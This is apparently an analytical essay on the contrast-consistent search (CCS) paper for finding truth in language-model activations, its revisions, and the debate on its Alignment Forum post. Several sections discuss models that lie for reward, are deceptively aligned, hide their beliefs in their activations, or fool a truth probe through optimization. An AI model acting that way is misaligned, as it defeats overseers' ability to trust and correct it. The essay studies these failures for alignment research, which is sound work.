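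These results are some of the best evidence in the paper that the probe detects something more general than the sentiment of a review. However, the researchers subtract the averages separately for each dataset, so applying a trained probe to a new dataset requires a batch of unlabeled questions from that dataset. According to the method section, they also decide separately for each test set which of the two groups to call "true". A probe that picked out the true answers in one dataset and the false ones in another would therefore score well on both. The transfer results show that one direction separates true from false in many datasets, but not that the same side is always "true". The researchers title this part "CCS finds a task-agnostic representation of truth", but in the text below they claim only that models "may" have such a representation and that CCS "may approximately" find it.

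In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate on layers in the middle of the network than on layers at the end. This suggests that CCS does not only recover what the model is about to output, because then it should work best on the last layer, which directly precedes the output.

The researchers also tried CCS where the model's output should be nearly useless. They used DeBERTa without the extra training on MNLI. This model has learned to fill in hidden words, so if no word is hidden, its most likely output at each position is the word already there. They put the proposed answer before the text of an Amazon review, in a sentence stating that the review expresses a positive or a negative sentiment, and applied CCS to the last token as usual. Its accuracy was 93.7%. To measure how much information the output at that token contained, they compared the scores it gave to "positive" and "negative"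 in the two versions of the text and calibrated the result, which gave an accuracy of 71.6%.

So CCS doesn't need a good output at the token it uses. But the researchers chose that token because its output should be uninformative. The same model might do much better if it were asked to fill in a hidden sentiment word, as it was trained to do, so the 22-point difference doesn't show that the activations contain knowledge the model couldn't express. The difference also comes from one model, one template and one of the easiest datasets.

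Finally, Burns and colleagues argue that truth is "salient" in the activations, or easy to find. CCS sometimes worked well when they trained it on a single contrast pair, though results varied widely between datasets. For each model and dataset, they used the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels to identify. The success of the simpler clustering methods also suggests that truth is salient, since a direction that several crude methods can find is probably prominent. This doesn't show that the most prominent direction will always be truth.

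### ELK, lying and the limits of the tests

Alignment motivates the paper more than it affects the experiments. The introduction begins with training objectives that reward false statements and proposes looking for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge", with both words in quotation marks. The method and results sections hardly mention future AI systems.

Burns and colleagues mention ELK in one short passage of the related work section, where they contrast "a worst-case theoretical problem" with their own empirical one. They don't mention ARC's human simulator, which reports what a person would believe instead of what the model knows. A reviewer who knew ELK only from this passage would have no particular reason to ask whether CCS can tell the two apart.

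The paper's most concrete example of deception, in the same section, is an AI system trained to win the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate and have reasons to lie. The system might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect, while its activations still represent whether it is lying. Zero-shot prompting would then be very unreliable, and so would methods that improve on zero-shot by making a model's outputs more consistent. CCS might still work, because it doesn't start from the outputs.

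In the limitations, Burns and colleagues write that they did not test CCS on models that actively lie or deceive, because they knew of no suitable test. They suggest lie detection as a future stress test, and add that CCS might need changes to ensure it recovers the truth rather than what the model says. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later provided a partial substitute for such a test with its "Bob" models and 12 datasets.

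The other main limitation is that CCS can succeed only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. A model could know the answer to a question and still not use that knowledge when the question appears in a prompt. The researchers write that it is unclear exactly when both conditions hold. Their datasets can't settle this for harder questions, because people already know the answers in all of them.

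In the conclusion, Burns and colleagues return to alignment and go beyond their results. They predict that language models will increasingly become parts of larger systems trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. A model that learned to lie for a higher reward would be "optimizing against human evaluators", and their judgment of its honesty would be unreliable. Burns and colleagues argue that unsupervised methods might still work, because these methods don't rely on people to judge the answers.

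That argument gives a reason to study unsupervised methods, and the experiments show that one of them works reasonably well on ordinary questions. The conclusion calls such methods "tractable and underexplored". Burns later continued in this direction by co-writing *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), which reports that training models without human labels gave results competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics and judging helpfulness.

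## What is known of the ICLR review, and how did the paper change?

ICLR publishes its reviews on OpenReview, and a public code repository, *ICLR2023-OpenReviewData*, has datasets of the 2023 reviews and the authors' replies. Neither was accessible for this comparison, so it omits the CCS paper's scores and its reviewers' requests. The review form and the conference's statistics give some idea of what the paper had to achieve, and its two arXiv versions show some of the changes.

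### What reviewers had to rate

*OpenReviewer*, an anonymous submission to the next year's ICLR about using language models to review papers, reprints the 2023 review form. Reviewers summarized the paper, listed its strengths and weaknesses, commented on its clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, and gave five numerical ratings. The table shows human reviewers' average ratings for the papers in that study's sample.

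| Rating | Scale | Meaning of the highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1–4 | All claims are correct and well supported | 3.18 |
| Technical novelty and significance | 1–4 | Significant contributions, absent from earlier work | 2.62 |
| Empirical novelty and significance | 1–4 | Significant contributions, absent from earlier work | 2.66 |
| Overall recommendation | 1–10 | Strong accept | 5.88 |
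| Reviewer's confidence | 1–5 | Absolutely certain | 3.67 |

The correctness rating covers the methods and whether the evidence supports the central claims. A 3 means some claims have minor issues, so minor issues were normal. On both novelty scales, a 3 means the contributions are significant and "somewhat new" and a 2 means they are marginal, so the average paper fell in between. For the overall recommendation, reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

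ICLR accepted the CCS paper as a poster. According to Paper Copilot, the average recommendation was 6.37 for posters, 4.63 for rejected papers and 5.13 for all submissions. (The 5.88 in the table is higher than the last figure, probably because the sample came from papers that were also on arXiv, which tended to score better.) The reviewers of a typical poster were therefore mildly in favor of it; three 6s and an 8, for example, average 6.5. But posters' averages ranged from 4.0 to 8.5, and at least one rejected paper averaged 7.2, so acceptance is weak evidence of the CCS paper's own score.

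According to lecture notes from Skoltech, a Russian university, each submission received at least three reviews. An area chair then wrote a meta-review, a senior area chair confirmed it, and the program chairs released the decision. *OpenReviewer* reports that the average review was just under 500 words. The record for the CCS paper therefore probably consists of three or four reviews of about a page each, plus the meta-review and any author replies.

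None of the five ratings is specifically about alignment. A reviewer who thought CCS important for AI safety could count that as significance, but the form combined significance and novelty in one number. *OpenReviewer* also reprints a human review of an accepted paper on animating faces from speech. The reviewer gave the paper a 6 and listed as its first weakness that the method doesn't beat other methods on some metrics. With reviewers like this one, it helps to beat a strong baseline even if that isn't the goal. This may be partly why the 4-point lead over zero-shot is so prominent in the CCS paper, although Burns and colleagues may just have thought it was their most impressive result.

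### Which versions can be compared?

The paper went through more versions than the two on arXiv. Burns and colleagues submitted one to ICLR in September 2022 and could revise it until the discussion with reviewers ended in November. The final conference version was due on 1 March 2023, and the second arXiv version appeared on 2 March 2024.

The first arXiv version came out 19 days after the discussion ended, so it may already include changes that ICLR's reviewers asked for. In its acknowledgements, Burns and colleagues thank "the anonymous reviewers" for feedback on earlier versions but don't name a conference, so these could be ICLR's reviewers or those of an earlier venue. If the ICLR reviews did change the paper, Burns and colleagues probably made some of the changes between the September submission and the December preprint, and comparing the arXiv versions can't reveal those.

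The changes between the arXiv versions may also be older than the second version, which is dated March 2024. Its reference list has nothing later than 2022, although critics had published *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* in 2023. Burns and colleagues may have finished the text for the conference and put it on arXiv a year later. But they don't explain when or why they made the changes, so it would be a mistake to read them as concessions to ICLR's reviewers or to later critics.

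### Small changes in wording

Both versions' introductions include the idea that an external source of truth, such as human labels, "may not actually be necessary". Burns and colleagues introduce it with "Our work suggests" in the first version, and in the second they write that their work "serves as a proof of concept" for it. The new wording is more modest, since a proof of concept need only work in a limited setting, but also firmer, since it is supposed to show that something can be done. The claim is much the same because both versions keep the "may".

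The caption of the opening figure changed more. In the first version, Burns and colleagues describe the method as "purely unsupervised, only leveraging the consistency of truth". In the second, it "uses no labels and no model outputs". The new caption no longer explains why CCS works, which makes it easier to defend, because CCS also relies on subtracting the averages and on a confidence loss that favors high-variance directions. The new caption also adds that the probabilities plotted in the figure come from the training data.

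Burns and colleagues added two notes about how they subtract the averages. They do it separately for each prompt template and, in the transfer tests, for each dataset. Readers of the first version lacked the second detail, which is important because it limits what one can conclude from the transfer tests.

The section on clustering gained a comparison with a 2016 paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Burns and colleagues say their own method is similar in spirit but needs no labels. Reviewers often ask for missing references like this, but authors also add them unprompted.

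### Normalization and the clustering scores

The largest technical change is in how Burns and colleagues rescale the activations after subtracting the averages. In the first version, they divide each activation by its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies across the texts, and do this separately for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. In the second version, they describe only the subtraction in the main text and move the rescaling to an appendix. There they divide all activations of the "Yes" texts by a single number, which depends on the average length of the activation vectors, and do the same for the "No" texts.

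Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 and another has one of 1. Dividing each by its own standard deviation makes them vary equally, while dividing both by the same number leaves the first varying ten times as much. The choice can matter a great deal for CRC-TPC, the clustering method that picks the direction of greatest variance. It should matter less for CCS, because the probe can compensate for either rescaling by changing its weights, although training may still reach a different solution.

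The reported accuracy of both clustering methods changed between the versions, while that of CCS did not. The table shows the averages in percent.

| Method and version | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC, 2022 | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| CRC-TPC, 2024 | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
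| CRC-BSS, 2022 | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
| CRC-BSS, 2024 | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| CCS, both | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |

CRC-TPC improved on every model, with the largest gain, 6.4 points, on T0. CRC-BSS, which looks for two tight clumps, improved on every model except T5. The supervised probe's averages changed by at most 0.2 points.

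The CCS results for every model are identical in both versions, including the standard deviations across templates. Since CCS starts from random weights, a new run would almost certainly have changed at least a few decimals. Burns and colleagues therefore seem to have rerun the clustering methods and the supervised probe but kept their old results for CCS. The condition labels in the appendix table of results with the misleading prefix fit this explanation. They were originally "Regular" and "Prefix" throughout, but in the revised table the clustering rows have "normal" and "confusion", as if someone had pasted in the output of a new run.

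It is unclear from the text whether the new description of the rescaling corrects the old one and also applies to the original CCS experiments, or applies only to the new runs. If it applies only to the new runs, the table compares CCS and clustering on differently prepared activations.

It is also unclear how the researchers prepared the text. In the first version, Burns and colleagues add a token marking the end of the text to every input for GPT-J, and remark that this "can make a difference". It plausibly could, because CCS uses the activations at the last token, which would then be the end marker instead of the end of the answer. In the second version, they replace this remark with rules for putting spaces, line breaks or separator tokens between question and answer. GPT-J's accuracy with CCS is 61.7% in both versions. The description of the inputs changed along with that of the rescaling,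 so it isn't certain that the rescaling caused the better clustering scores.

In the new scores, CCS's average lead over CRC-TPC shrank from 2.0 points to 1.1, and its lead over CRC-BSS from 1.4 to 1.0. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at up to 0.8 points, so these differences are small. In the first version, CRC-BSS was more accurate than CCS only on RoBERTa, but in the second it was also more accurate on GPT-J and T0. Most of CCS's remaining lead comes from T5. Averaged over the other four models included in the mean, CCS leads CRC-BSS by only about a quarter of a point and CRC-TPC by about half a point.

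This result makes a weaker case for the consistency and confidence losses than the original one did, but it supports the paper's claim that truth is easy to find in a model's activations. Clustering also looks more robust to the misleading prefix than before. In the first version, the prefix lowered the average accuracy of CRC-BSS from 69.8% to 68.6%. In the second, accuracy barely changes, from 70.2% to 70.3%.

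### What stayed the same

Burns and colleagues did not change the abstract. It still describes the method as working in a "purely unsupervised way", a phrase they removed from the figure caption, and it still gives the 4-point lead as an average across six models instead of five. The headings are also the same, including "CCS finds a task-agnostic representation of truth" and "Truth is a salient feature". So if a reviewer or anyone else objected to the words "truth" and "knowledge", the changes between the two versions show little sign of it.

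The researchers still use the test labels to decide which group of answers to call "true", and still report no experiment with the alternative based on "and" and "or". The limitations, the conclusion and the passage on ELK are also unchanged.

Some mistakes also went uncorrected. Both versions contain the phrase "CCS indeed transfer wells" and an error in the appendix's formula for statistical significance. Burns and colleagues use a Wald test, which divides the square of a difference by the square of its standard error, but they forgot to square the difference. For the lead over zero-shot, the printed formula gives 0.04 / 0.008² = 625. The correct value is 0.04² / 0.008² = 25, which is still significant at the 0.00001 level they report.

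## How did the forum post place the method in an alignment scheme?

The ICLR paper's conclusion suggests that unsupervised methods might keep working when people can no longer judge a model's answers. Burns argues for this at length in the post. He calls the argument a rough sketch, warns that he often changes his mind about details, and expects some of its hypotheses to be wrong. He still thinks sketching a possible complete solution is useful because it guides his experiments.

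Burns's goal is to make language models honest with a method that still works when they know more than people do. He calls such a future model GPT-n. If developers trained one to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it became very good at predicting next year's news, it would in some sense know things nobody else knows. Burns writes that we don't know how to recover this knowledge "even in principle".

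In an interview published in January 2023, Burns said he focuses on honesty because every alignment failure that scares him involves an AI system deceiving people. If a model were always honest, people could ask whether it was going to do something dangerous and stop it if the answer was yes. He doesn't commit to a precise definition of honesty, but in a footnote to the post he offers the practical criterion of whether it would basically be fine to act as though the model's outputs were true.

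### Why human feedback stops working

Burns expects that rewarding GPT-n for statements people judge to be true, the obvious way to make it truthful, will fail in one of two ways when people can't judge. If GPT-n makes only claims that people can check, most of its knowledge goes unused, and it may lose out to less restricted models. If it also makes other claims, people may reward false ones that look right.

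Experiments don't easily reveal this problem. OpenAI's GPT-3, Burns's example of a model from the time, was no better than human level, so human feedback was more or less enough. A method could therefore make GPT-3 truthful and still fail on GPT-n. Burns worried that much experimental alignment research had this flaw, and that much theoretical research was either ungrounded or intractable.

Burns proposes to avoid the problem by studying methods that use no human judgments. For such a method, it may not matter whether a model knows more or less than people. If the method works on questions people can answer, that is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. He also excludes methods that use the model's own outputs, because GPT-3's outputs are essentially predictions of what people would write. A method that relied on them would reintroduce human mistakes.

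This also helps explain why he wrote for alignment researchers. In the interview, he said a huge fraction of them were trying to improve human supervision, for example through debate, in which AI systems argue and a person decides who is right. He thought such approaches had a reasonable chance of working, but that the field was too young for so many people to settle on them. He wanted more researchers to start from first principles. In the post, he tells these researchers they should feel "less wedded to existing proposals".

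### Does it matter whether a method uses labels?

Burns himself points out a weakness in the argument. He guesses that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", whereas GPT-n may also represent what it has worked out for itself. If so, CCS could succeed on the older models by finding human opinion, and its success would be little evidence that it can find GPT-n's own beliefs. The commenter who was apparently Paul Christiano had a similar reservation, that human level is a special point for language models, however one probes them, because they learn from human-written text.

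The same commenter thought that how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether a method uses labels. Suppose researchers train a probe on labeled questions with regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions. If truth is a single direction in the activations, reading that direction is much simpler than calculating which answer would look true to a person. Training should then produce an honest probe, even though both strategies fit the labels. If the model represents truth in a complicated way, supervised training may fail, but CCS and clustering may fail too, because they also search for something simple.

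Burns had written that other researchers neglected unsupervised methods because they thought them hopeless, but he replied that he had probably slightly misunderstood their reasons. He agreed that clustering needs a simple representation of truth, but his broader aim was to list enough properties of truth that nothing else in the model has all of them. Such a list might identify truth even where truth isn't a single direction. He added that CCS can train a small neural network instead of a linear probe, which in preliminary experiments worked about as well but less reliably.

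The commenter thought that adding labels could only make a method more likely to work, but that a method that needs them has probably just fitted the labeled questions. Doing without labels would therefore mostly be a way to check a method. Burns largely agreed.

The commenter seems right that omitting labels doesn't by itself lead a probe to the truth, but it does remove a bias. If people mislabel some questions, "what a human would say" fits the labels better than the truth does, so supervised training favors it. CCS doesn't favor human opinion in this way, but it doesn't favor the truth either, because both satisfy the rule about negation. Burns therefore needs further arguments to show that CCS would find the truth rather than human opinion.

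His later work with Wen and colleagues supports a more modest version of the claim. They trained a chat assistant from a base version of Haiku 3.5 without human supervision, and it outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision. This suggests that human labels are less necessary than they seem, but it doesn't test whether the approach works where people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

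### Why Burns doesn't require a worst-case solution

ARC presented its report on eliciting latent knowledge as part of a plan for solving alignment "in the worst case". Burns works on a similar problem but is willing to rely on structure that neural networks happen to have, even if nobody can prove they must have it. In the interview, he said real deep learning systems aren't worst-case systems and generalize remarkably well.

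The post gives several examples of such structure. In word embeddings, the numbers for "king" minus those for "man" plus those for "woman" roughly equal those for "queen". Language models also seem to represent the sentiment of a text as a direction. Some image models learn without category labels, yet a linear probe on their activations can sort photographs into categories with high accuracy. Burns infers that truth may have a simple representation too, and he would bet that this kind of structure will more or less persist in the first superhuman language models.

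One commenter regretted this reliance on incidental properties, because a solution based on them probably won't be "robust enough to optimize against". Suppose a probe wrongly classifies one in 1,000 dangerous plans as safe. If someone uses it to check a single dangerous plan, it will almost certainly flag the plan. But if an AI system searches through 100,000 dangerous plans for ones that pass, it will find about 100. Training a model to score well on the probe could be even worse, since the model might learn activations that score well without becoming more truthful. The commenter also mentioned that an AI system might manipulate its own thoughts to fool the probe, but considered this less important.

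Burns agreed that the proposal would not withstand such optimization and said he had forgotten to mention this important point. It didn't worry him much, because he saw his problem as a more tractable part of the full one that still contained much of its difficulty. He thought that even without optimization, a solution might provide something like "aligned superintelligent oracle models" (very capable systems that answer questions honestly), which researchers could use to find more robust methods.

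That is a reasonable defense as long as people use the probe only to check a model, but they might find it hard to limit themselves to that. When another reader asked how CCS could help with open-ended questions, Burns suggested rejection sampling, generating many texts and keeping only those that pass a test. He also suggested training a model to write text that people find useful and that a method like CCS rates as correct. Both approaches optimize against the probe, the second much more strongly.

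### Would GPT-n represent whether a sentence is true?

Burns doesn't expect CCS in its published form to find what GPT-n "actually believes", and he gives three reasons. The method isn't reliable enough yet, GPT-n may not represent whether a given sentence is true, and even if it does, the probe may find "what a human would say" instead. He isn't very worried about reliability, because he sees CCS as a prototype with many easy improvements left. He takes the other two problems more seriously.

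A model can have knowledge that it doesn't connect with sentences. Burns gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that plays board games at a superhuman level. Its concepts have no link to language, so a probe that compares "Yes" and "No" texts could not find them. GPT-n processes language but might still not use its best knowledge of the world to judge each sentence it reads.

Burns nevertheless expects GPT-n to represent whether sentences are true even when no person can judge them, or to do so after an easy change to its prompt or training. He imagines a prompt of very hard questions with correct answers that GPT-n can give and people can't. A good predictor should continue with more correct answers. To detect that the answers so far are correct, it must compare them with what it has learned. Computing whether a text is true would then help it predict what comes next, just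 as the sentiment of a review helps to predict the rest of the review.

This is only a thought experiment, since people couldn't write such a prompt. Another reader doubted that ordinary training would create much pressure to represent truth rather than what the most accurate authors would say. In that case, a probe could extend those authors' views to new questions but couldn't reveal errors they all share. Burns thought this was probably right by default in many settings. But he expected actual truth to improve a model's predictions in at least some settings, and suspected that this would be enough.

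Changing the prompt might also help. If the prompt led GPT-n to assign a reasonable probability that a truthful, superhuman author wrote the text, it would have to predict what such an author would write next. Burns thinks it should be much easier to make a model "think about" whether a statement is true than to make it output the answer, and his plan requires only the first.

This part of the plan most concerned the commenter who was apparently Christiano. They accepted the thought experiment and the conclusion that GPT-n would in some sense represent truth. But a model can represent something in a form that no simple probe can read. They wanted to know whether reporting the truth would be simpler than using the same knowledge to give whatever answer gets the lowest loss in training, and didn't find the post very convincing on this. They suggested trying these methods on systems that play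 Go, which don't learn from true sentences, and Burns said he was already working on this type of thing.

Their estimates were fairly close, however. The commenter thought that reporting the truth was probably simpler, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave his own hypothesis a probability of about 75–80%, but most of that came from the possibility of modifying GPT-n. Taken literally, this means he thought it less than 40% likely that GPT-n would represent truth in the right way without modification. He therefore relied heavily on changes to prompts and training that the post only sketches.

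### How many truth-like features are there?

Even if GPT-n represents the truth, Burns thinks that CCS is likely by default to have trouble telling it from "what a human would say". He calls anything that behaves like truth under negation a truth-like feature, and his solution rests on four hypotheses:

- GPT-n consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
- A method like CCS can find all of them.
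- One of them is whether a text is actually true, as far as GPT-n can tell.
- Researchers can identify that one without human labels.

The argument for a small number is that computing most truth-like features would usually not help a model. On a random question, it may help to compute what is true and what a person would say, but it would rarely help to compute what Bill Gates in particular would say unless the prompt calls for it.

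Burns suggests finding all the features by running CCS once, then repeatedly searching for another direction with a low loss whose answers don't correlate with those already found. If people are right about 95% of the questions, and half the answers are "Yes", then the truth and human opinion have a correlation of about 0.9. If the search had already found human opinion, requiring the next direction to be uncorrelated with it would exclude the truth. Avoiding this would require using questions on which the two often disagree, or allowing substantial correlation.

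If the search works, choosing the right feature from the remaining candidates should take very little information. A bit is the answer to one yes–no question that rules out half the candidates, so choosing one of N features takes log₂ N bits. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight features, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, probably wouldn't be very different. He suggested that narrowing the candidates this far might be "almost the full problem". By comparison, the paper's supervised probes typically train on 600 labeled questions per dataset, which can provide up to 600 bits.

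But a bit is useful only if it rules out some of the remaining candidates. Any truth-like feature worth considering will classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true, so a thousand labels of this kind would rule out none of them. The labels would only show which side of each direction is "true", which CCS also leaves open. To choose between GPT-n's belief and human opinion, researchers need questions on which the two differ, and those are the questions for which human labels are missing or wrong. The small number of bits makes the problem look easier than it is, because it doesn't measure how hard each bit is to get.

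### A model with 2^d truth-like features

One commenter called the hypothesis of a few features too optimistic and constructed a counterexample. Suppose a model has three activations and stores each of three facts in its own activation, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Negating a fact flips the sign, so the first becomes (−1, 0, 0). A probe with weights 5, −5 and 5 and no constant term gives the first and third facts a probability of about 0.993 and the second about 0.007. For their negations, these numbers are reversed. The two probabilities in each pair add to 1, and one is close to zero, so the CCS loss is tiny.

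Any combination of 5 and −5 as weights has the same loss, which gives 2³ = 8 probes, one for each way of labeling the three facts true or false. With d activations there are 2^d probes. For d = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰¹ truth-like features, all with the same loss.

The commenter didn't think real models store facts this way, but expected them to encode groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. If a model can represent the truth by combining such groups, other combinations will also be consistent under negation. With a few hundred groups, there would again be far too many combinations to list. There would be even more directions that are only approximately truth-like, which are the kind CCS finds in practice.

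Another reader objected that a model has too few parameters to compute exponentially many features, and estimated that the number of features grows at most about as fast as d² log d. The original commenter replied that "feature" in the counterexample means only a direction with a low CCS loss, and that CCS searches for such directions.

Both of them can be right. Burns's first hypothesis is about features that the model consistently represents, and the limit on computation makes it more plausible that there are few of those. The counterexample is a serious problem for the second hypothesis, that a search can find them. A model might compute only two truth-like features and still have a vast number of directions with a low loss, most of them useless mixtures. The search would need a way to recognize the features the model computes, and the commenter didn't know what this would be.

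The counterexample is artificial, but there is some evidence of the same problem in real models. *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* reports that many linear probes at right angles to one another achieve both low loss and high accuracy. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* describes CCS as one of a family of methods that each start from a property that is supposed to identify the model's knowledge, or a small number of features that include it. Consistency under negation is not such a property on its own if a vast number of features satisfy it.

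Choosing one of 2^1000 features takes only 1,000 bits, and the commenter noted that the approach might therefore still work with thousands of bits. In the example, however, each bit gives the truth of one fact and no information about the others, so researchers would have to label every fact, which defeats the purpose. If the model stores facts in groups, researchers would need at least one bit per group, including groups about which people know nothing.

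### Could stricter tests of consistency help?

Another commenter suggested reducing the number of candidates by testing logical relations besides negation. If a feature classifies both P and "if P, then Q" as true, it should also classify Q as true. Researchers could check this after running CCS or add it to the loss. The commenter expected a superhuman model's own beliefs to be more consistent than its simulation of a person, partly because it takes extra effort to keep a false picture of the world coherent.

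This would eliminate some mixtures. If the three facts in the example are P, Q and "P and Q", the first two determine the third, so only four of the eight probes remain. But logic can't distinguish the truth from a consistent false view, and it doesn't help with facts that have no logical connection.

The commenter who was apparently Christiano was more optimistic. They thought rival features wouldn't be a big problem if truth has a very simple representation, such as a direction. Calculating which answers look true to people would be much more complicated than a linear probe, and stricter consistency checks could easily rule out simpler rivals. On this view, the number of possible directions matters less than how simple the right one is. But a model that often predicts what people will say may well already calculate which answers look true to them and store the result as another direction,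 which a probe could read just as easily.

A later comment on the counterexample proposes a test that avoids choosing a single feature. To check whether a plan is bad, researchers would search for any consistent probe that separates it from obviously good plans. If the model "knows" that the plan is bad, such a probe should exist, whatever a simulated person would think. The test would also reject some good plans that merely look bad to people, which may be acceptable. In the three-fact example, though, every statement has a consistent probe that separates it from the rest, so every plan would fail. The comment says the method would have to exclude uninteresting probes by how simple or prominent they are, so the problem of simplicity comes back.

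### The "I don't know" test

If the search still leaves two features, GPT-n's belief and "what a human would say", Burns proposes a test for telling them apart, which a footnote credits to Beth Barnes. People know less than GPT-n, so on very hard questions the human feature should be close to 50%, while GPT-n's belief should be close to 0 or 100%. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities of truth.

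| Statement | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven is a prime number" | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| "Nine is a prime number" | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A claim in chemistry that nobody has tested | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| A claim in mathematics that nobody has studied | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Feature B would be GPT-n's belief. To identify it, researchers only need to know that people have no idea whether the last two statements are true. They can then use the feature on other questions, including ones people are mistaken about.

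A commenter called Ansh objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant information. In ARC's vault example, an owner watching faked footage would be sure that the diamond is safe. A simulation of the owner would be just as sure, so the difference in confidence would disappear.

Burns replied that researchers can avoid cases like the vault and choose questions on which people have no real opinion. Ansh accepted this and agreed that the strategy "might just work". The reply seems to answer the objection, because the test needs only some questions on which a simulated person would be unsure.

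The confidence loss in CCS penalizes uncertainty, so a probe trained on the hard questions would tend to avoid the uncertain answers that are supposed to identify the human feature. Researchers would have to train it on questions that people can answer and hope that it remains well calibrated on the hard ones. Another difficulty is that the test separates only unsure features from confident ones. GPT-n might also represent what an overconfident expert or another AI system would say, and these features could be as confident as the one for its own beliefs.

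### Telling an honest simulation from a lying one

Burns discusses one such case, in which GPT-n also represents "what a misaligned AI system would say". This system would know as much as GPT-n and sometimes lie, so the "I don't know" test wouldn't work. He supposes that researchers have found both features but can't tell which is which. They would still know that the misaligned system lies whenever the two features disagree.

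He thinks lying has to be deliberate, so the simulation of a liar must keep track of when it is lying. In the interview, he imagined something like a neuron for "Am I in deceptive mode?", or a more complicated pattern that a medium-sized neural network could detect. Researchers would therefore train a classifier on each simulation's activations to predict which questions the two simulations disagree on. The simulation whose activations give the better predictions should be the liar. For example, if one classifier predicts the disagreements with 90% accuracy and the other with 65%, the first was trained on the simulation of the misaligned system.

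This test needs no labels either, but its assumptions are harder to accept. An honest system might also represent where a liar would lie, for instance because it recognizes questions on which lying would be advantageous, and the gap between the two classifiers could then vanish. GPT-n is also a single network, and the post doesn't explain how to separate the activations of one simulation from those of the other. Burns says he is leaving out details, and he calls the claim that a liar must be "aware" of its lies a hypothesis.

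He also assumes that the simulated liar doesn't know about the test. His reason, given in a footnote, is that GPT-n would use the feature for its ordinary predictions, so the feature would have developed independently of his proposal.

### What if GPT-n hides its beliefs?

Early in the post, Burns assumes that GPT-n does not actively try to obscure its internal representations. The model may still output falsehoods, or even lie, as long as its activations show what it "believes". This assumption allows many of the cases that motivated him, but excludes a model that disguises its activations as well as its words.

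After accepting the "I don't know" test, Ansh suggested that a deceptive model that understood its situation might perform well in training and later produce only activations that match the beliefs of a simulated person. Neither CCS nor the two tests could then find the truth, because the relevant activations wouldn't contain it. Ansh considered this close to a worst case, but was worried enough to want a check during training that selects against the human simulator.

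Another commenter thought that a superhuman model would probably recognize the proposed prompts as attempts to elicit its beliefs, and that a model disposed to conceal its beliefs wouldn't represent them in response. This objection applies to the modifications that much of Burns's 75–80% depends on, since a prompt that suggests a truthful superhuman author helps only if the model responds by representing what it believes.

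## Which claims and caveats appear in only one of the two texts?

Midway through the post, Burns lists things he thinks the paper does not show, and then things he thinks it does. This section compares each item with the paper's December 2022 version, which was the one online when he wrote the post.

### Six things the paper doesn't show

Burns's first item is that the results don't show whether future models will represent truth simply, for instance as a direction, when people don't know the answer. He expects that they will, but calls this a prediction. In the paper's limitations, Burns and colleagues leave open the question of when a model judges the statements it processes, but they don't warn that success on current models might not carry over to later ones. If anything, their conclusion could lead readers to infer that it will, because they mention the success of CCS right after expressing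 the hope that unsupervised methods will work on models that lie for reward.

The post also says that the paper doesn't show that existing models have beliefs "in a very meaningful sense". Burns suspects that future models will, though he doesn't know in what sense, and he doesn't think his plan depends on it. The paper has no such statement. The quotation marks around "beliefs" and "knowledge" in its introduction suggest the same reservation, but its title and abstract refer to knowledge without them.

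The third item is the most important caveat missing from the paper. Burns writes that the results don't show that anyone can distinguish what a model "believes" from what a human would say, and adds that the paper "doesn't worry about this problem". The nearest thing in the paper is a remark that lie detection may require changes to make CCS recover the truth "rather than what the model says". That remark concerns the model's output, which CCS outperformed in several of the paper's experiments. What a human would say is a different problem because it may be a feature of the activations, so CCS could find it even when the output is wrong. The paper gives human error as a reason to distrust outputs, but Burns's post adds that the same errors may also be in the activations that CCS uses.

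The paper's experiments couldn't have revealed this problem. The answers in the ten datasets ultimately come from people, so a probe that tracked human opinion could score as well as one that tracked the truth, or better if some labels were wrong. If people had mislabeled 12 of 400 test questions, a probe that perfectly identified the truth would score 97%, while one that perfectly predicted the labelers' answers would score 100%.

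Burns and colleagues had probably thought of this. In the paper's acknowledgements, they thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for discussions about the work's longer-term impacts. Burns thanks both again in the post and credits Barnes with the "I don't know" test, which addresses this problem. They may have left the problem out of a nine-page paper about current models because they saw it as one for future models, but neither text gives a reason.

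Burns's fourth item is that the paper doesn't show that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge, which he attributes to a lack of good ways to test this. The paper describes its problem as including cases where people can't evaluate what a model knows, but readers have to infer from the dataset descriptions that people can answer the questions in its tests.

Both texts include the fifth item, that nobody has tested CCS on models that actively deceive. Both explain that suitable tests didn't exist and acknowledge that the method might need changes. The post also mentions "deceptively aligned" systems, which behave well only because doing so serves some other goal. The paper's wording is a little more hopeful, suggesting that CCS "may still be able to detect" lying by a system trained to play Diplomacy.

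Only the Alignment Forum post describes CCS as an unfinished method. Burns writes that it still "gets random accuracy occasionally" and may work less consistently in autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time. He doesn't understand why, but says the team didn't try hard to fix it. The paper comes closest to this caveat when it lists better reliability among "straightforward improvements".

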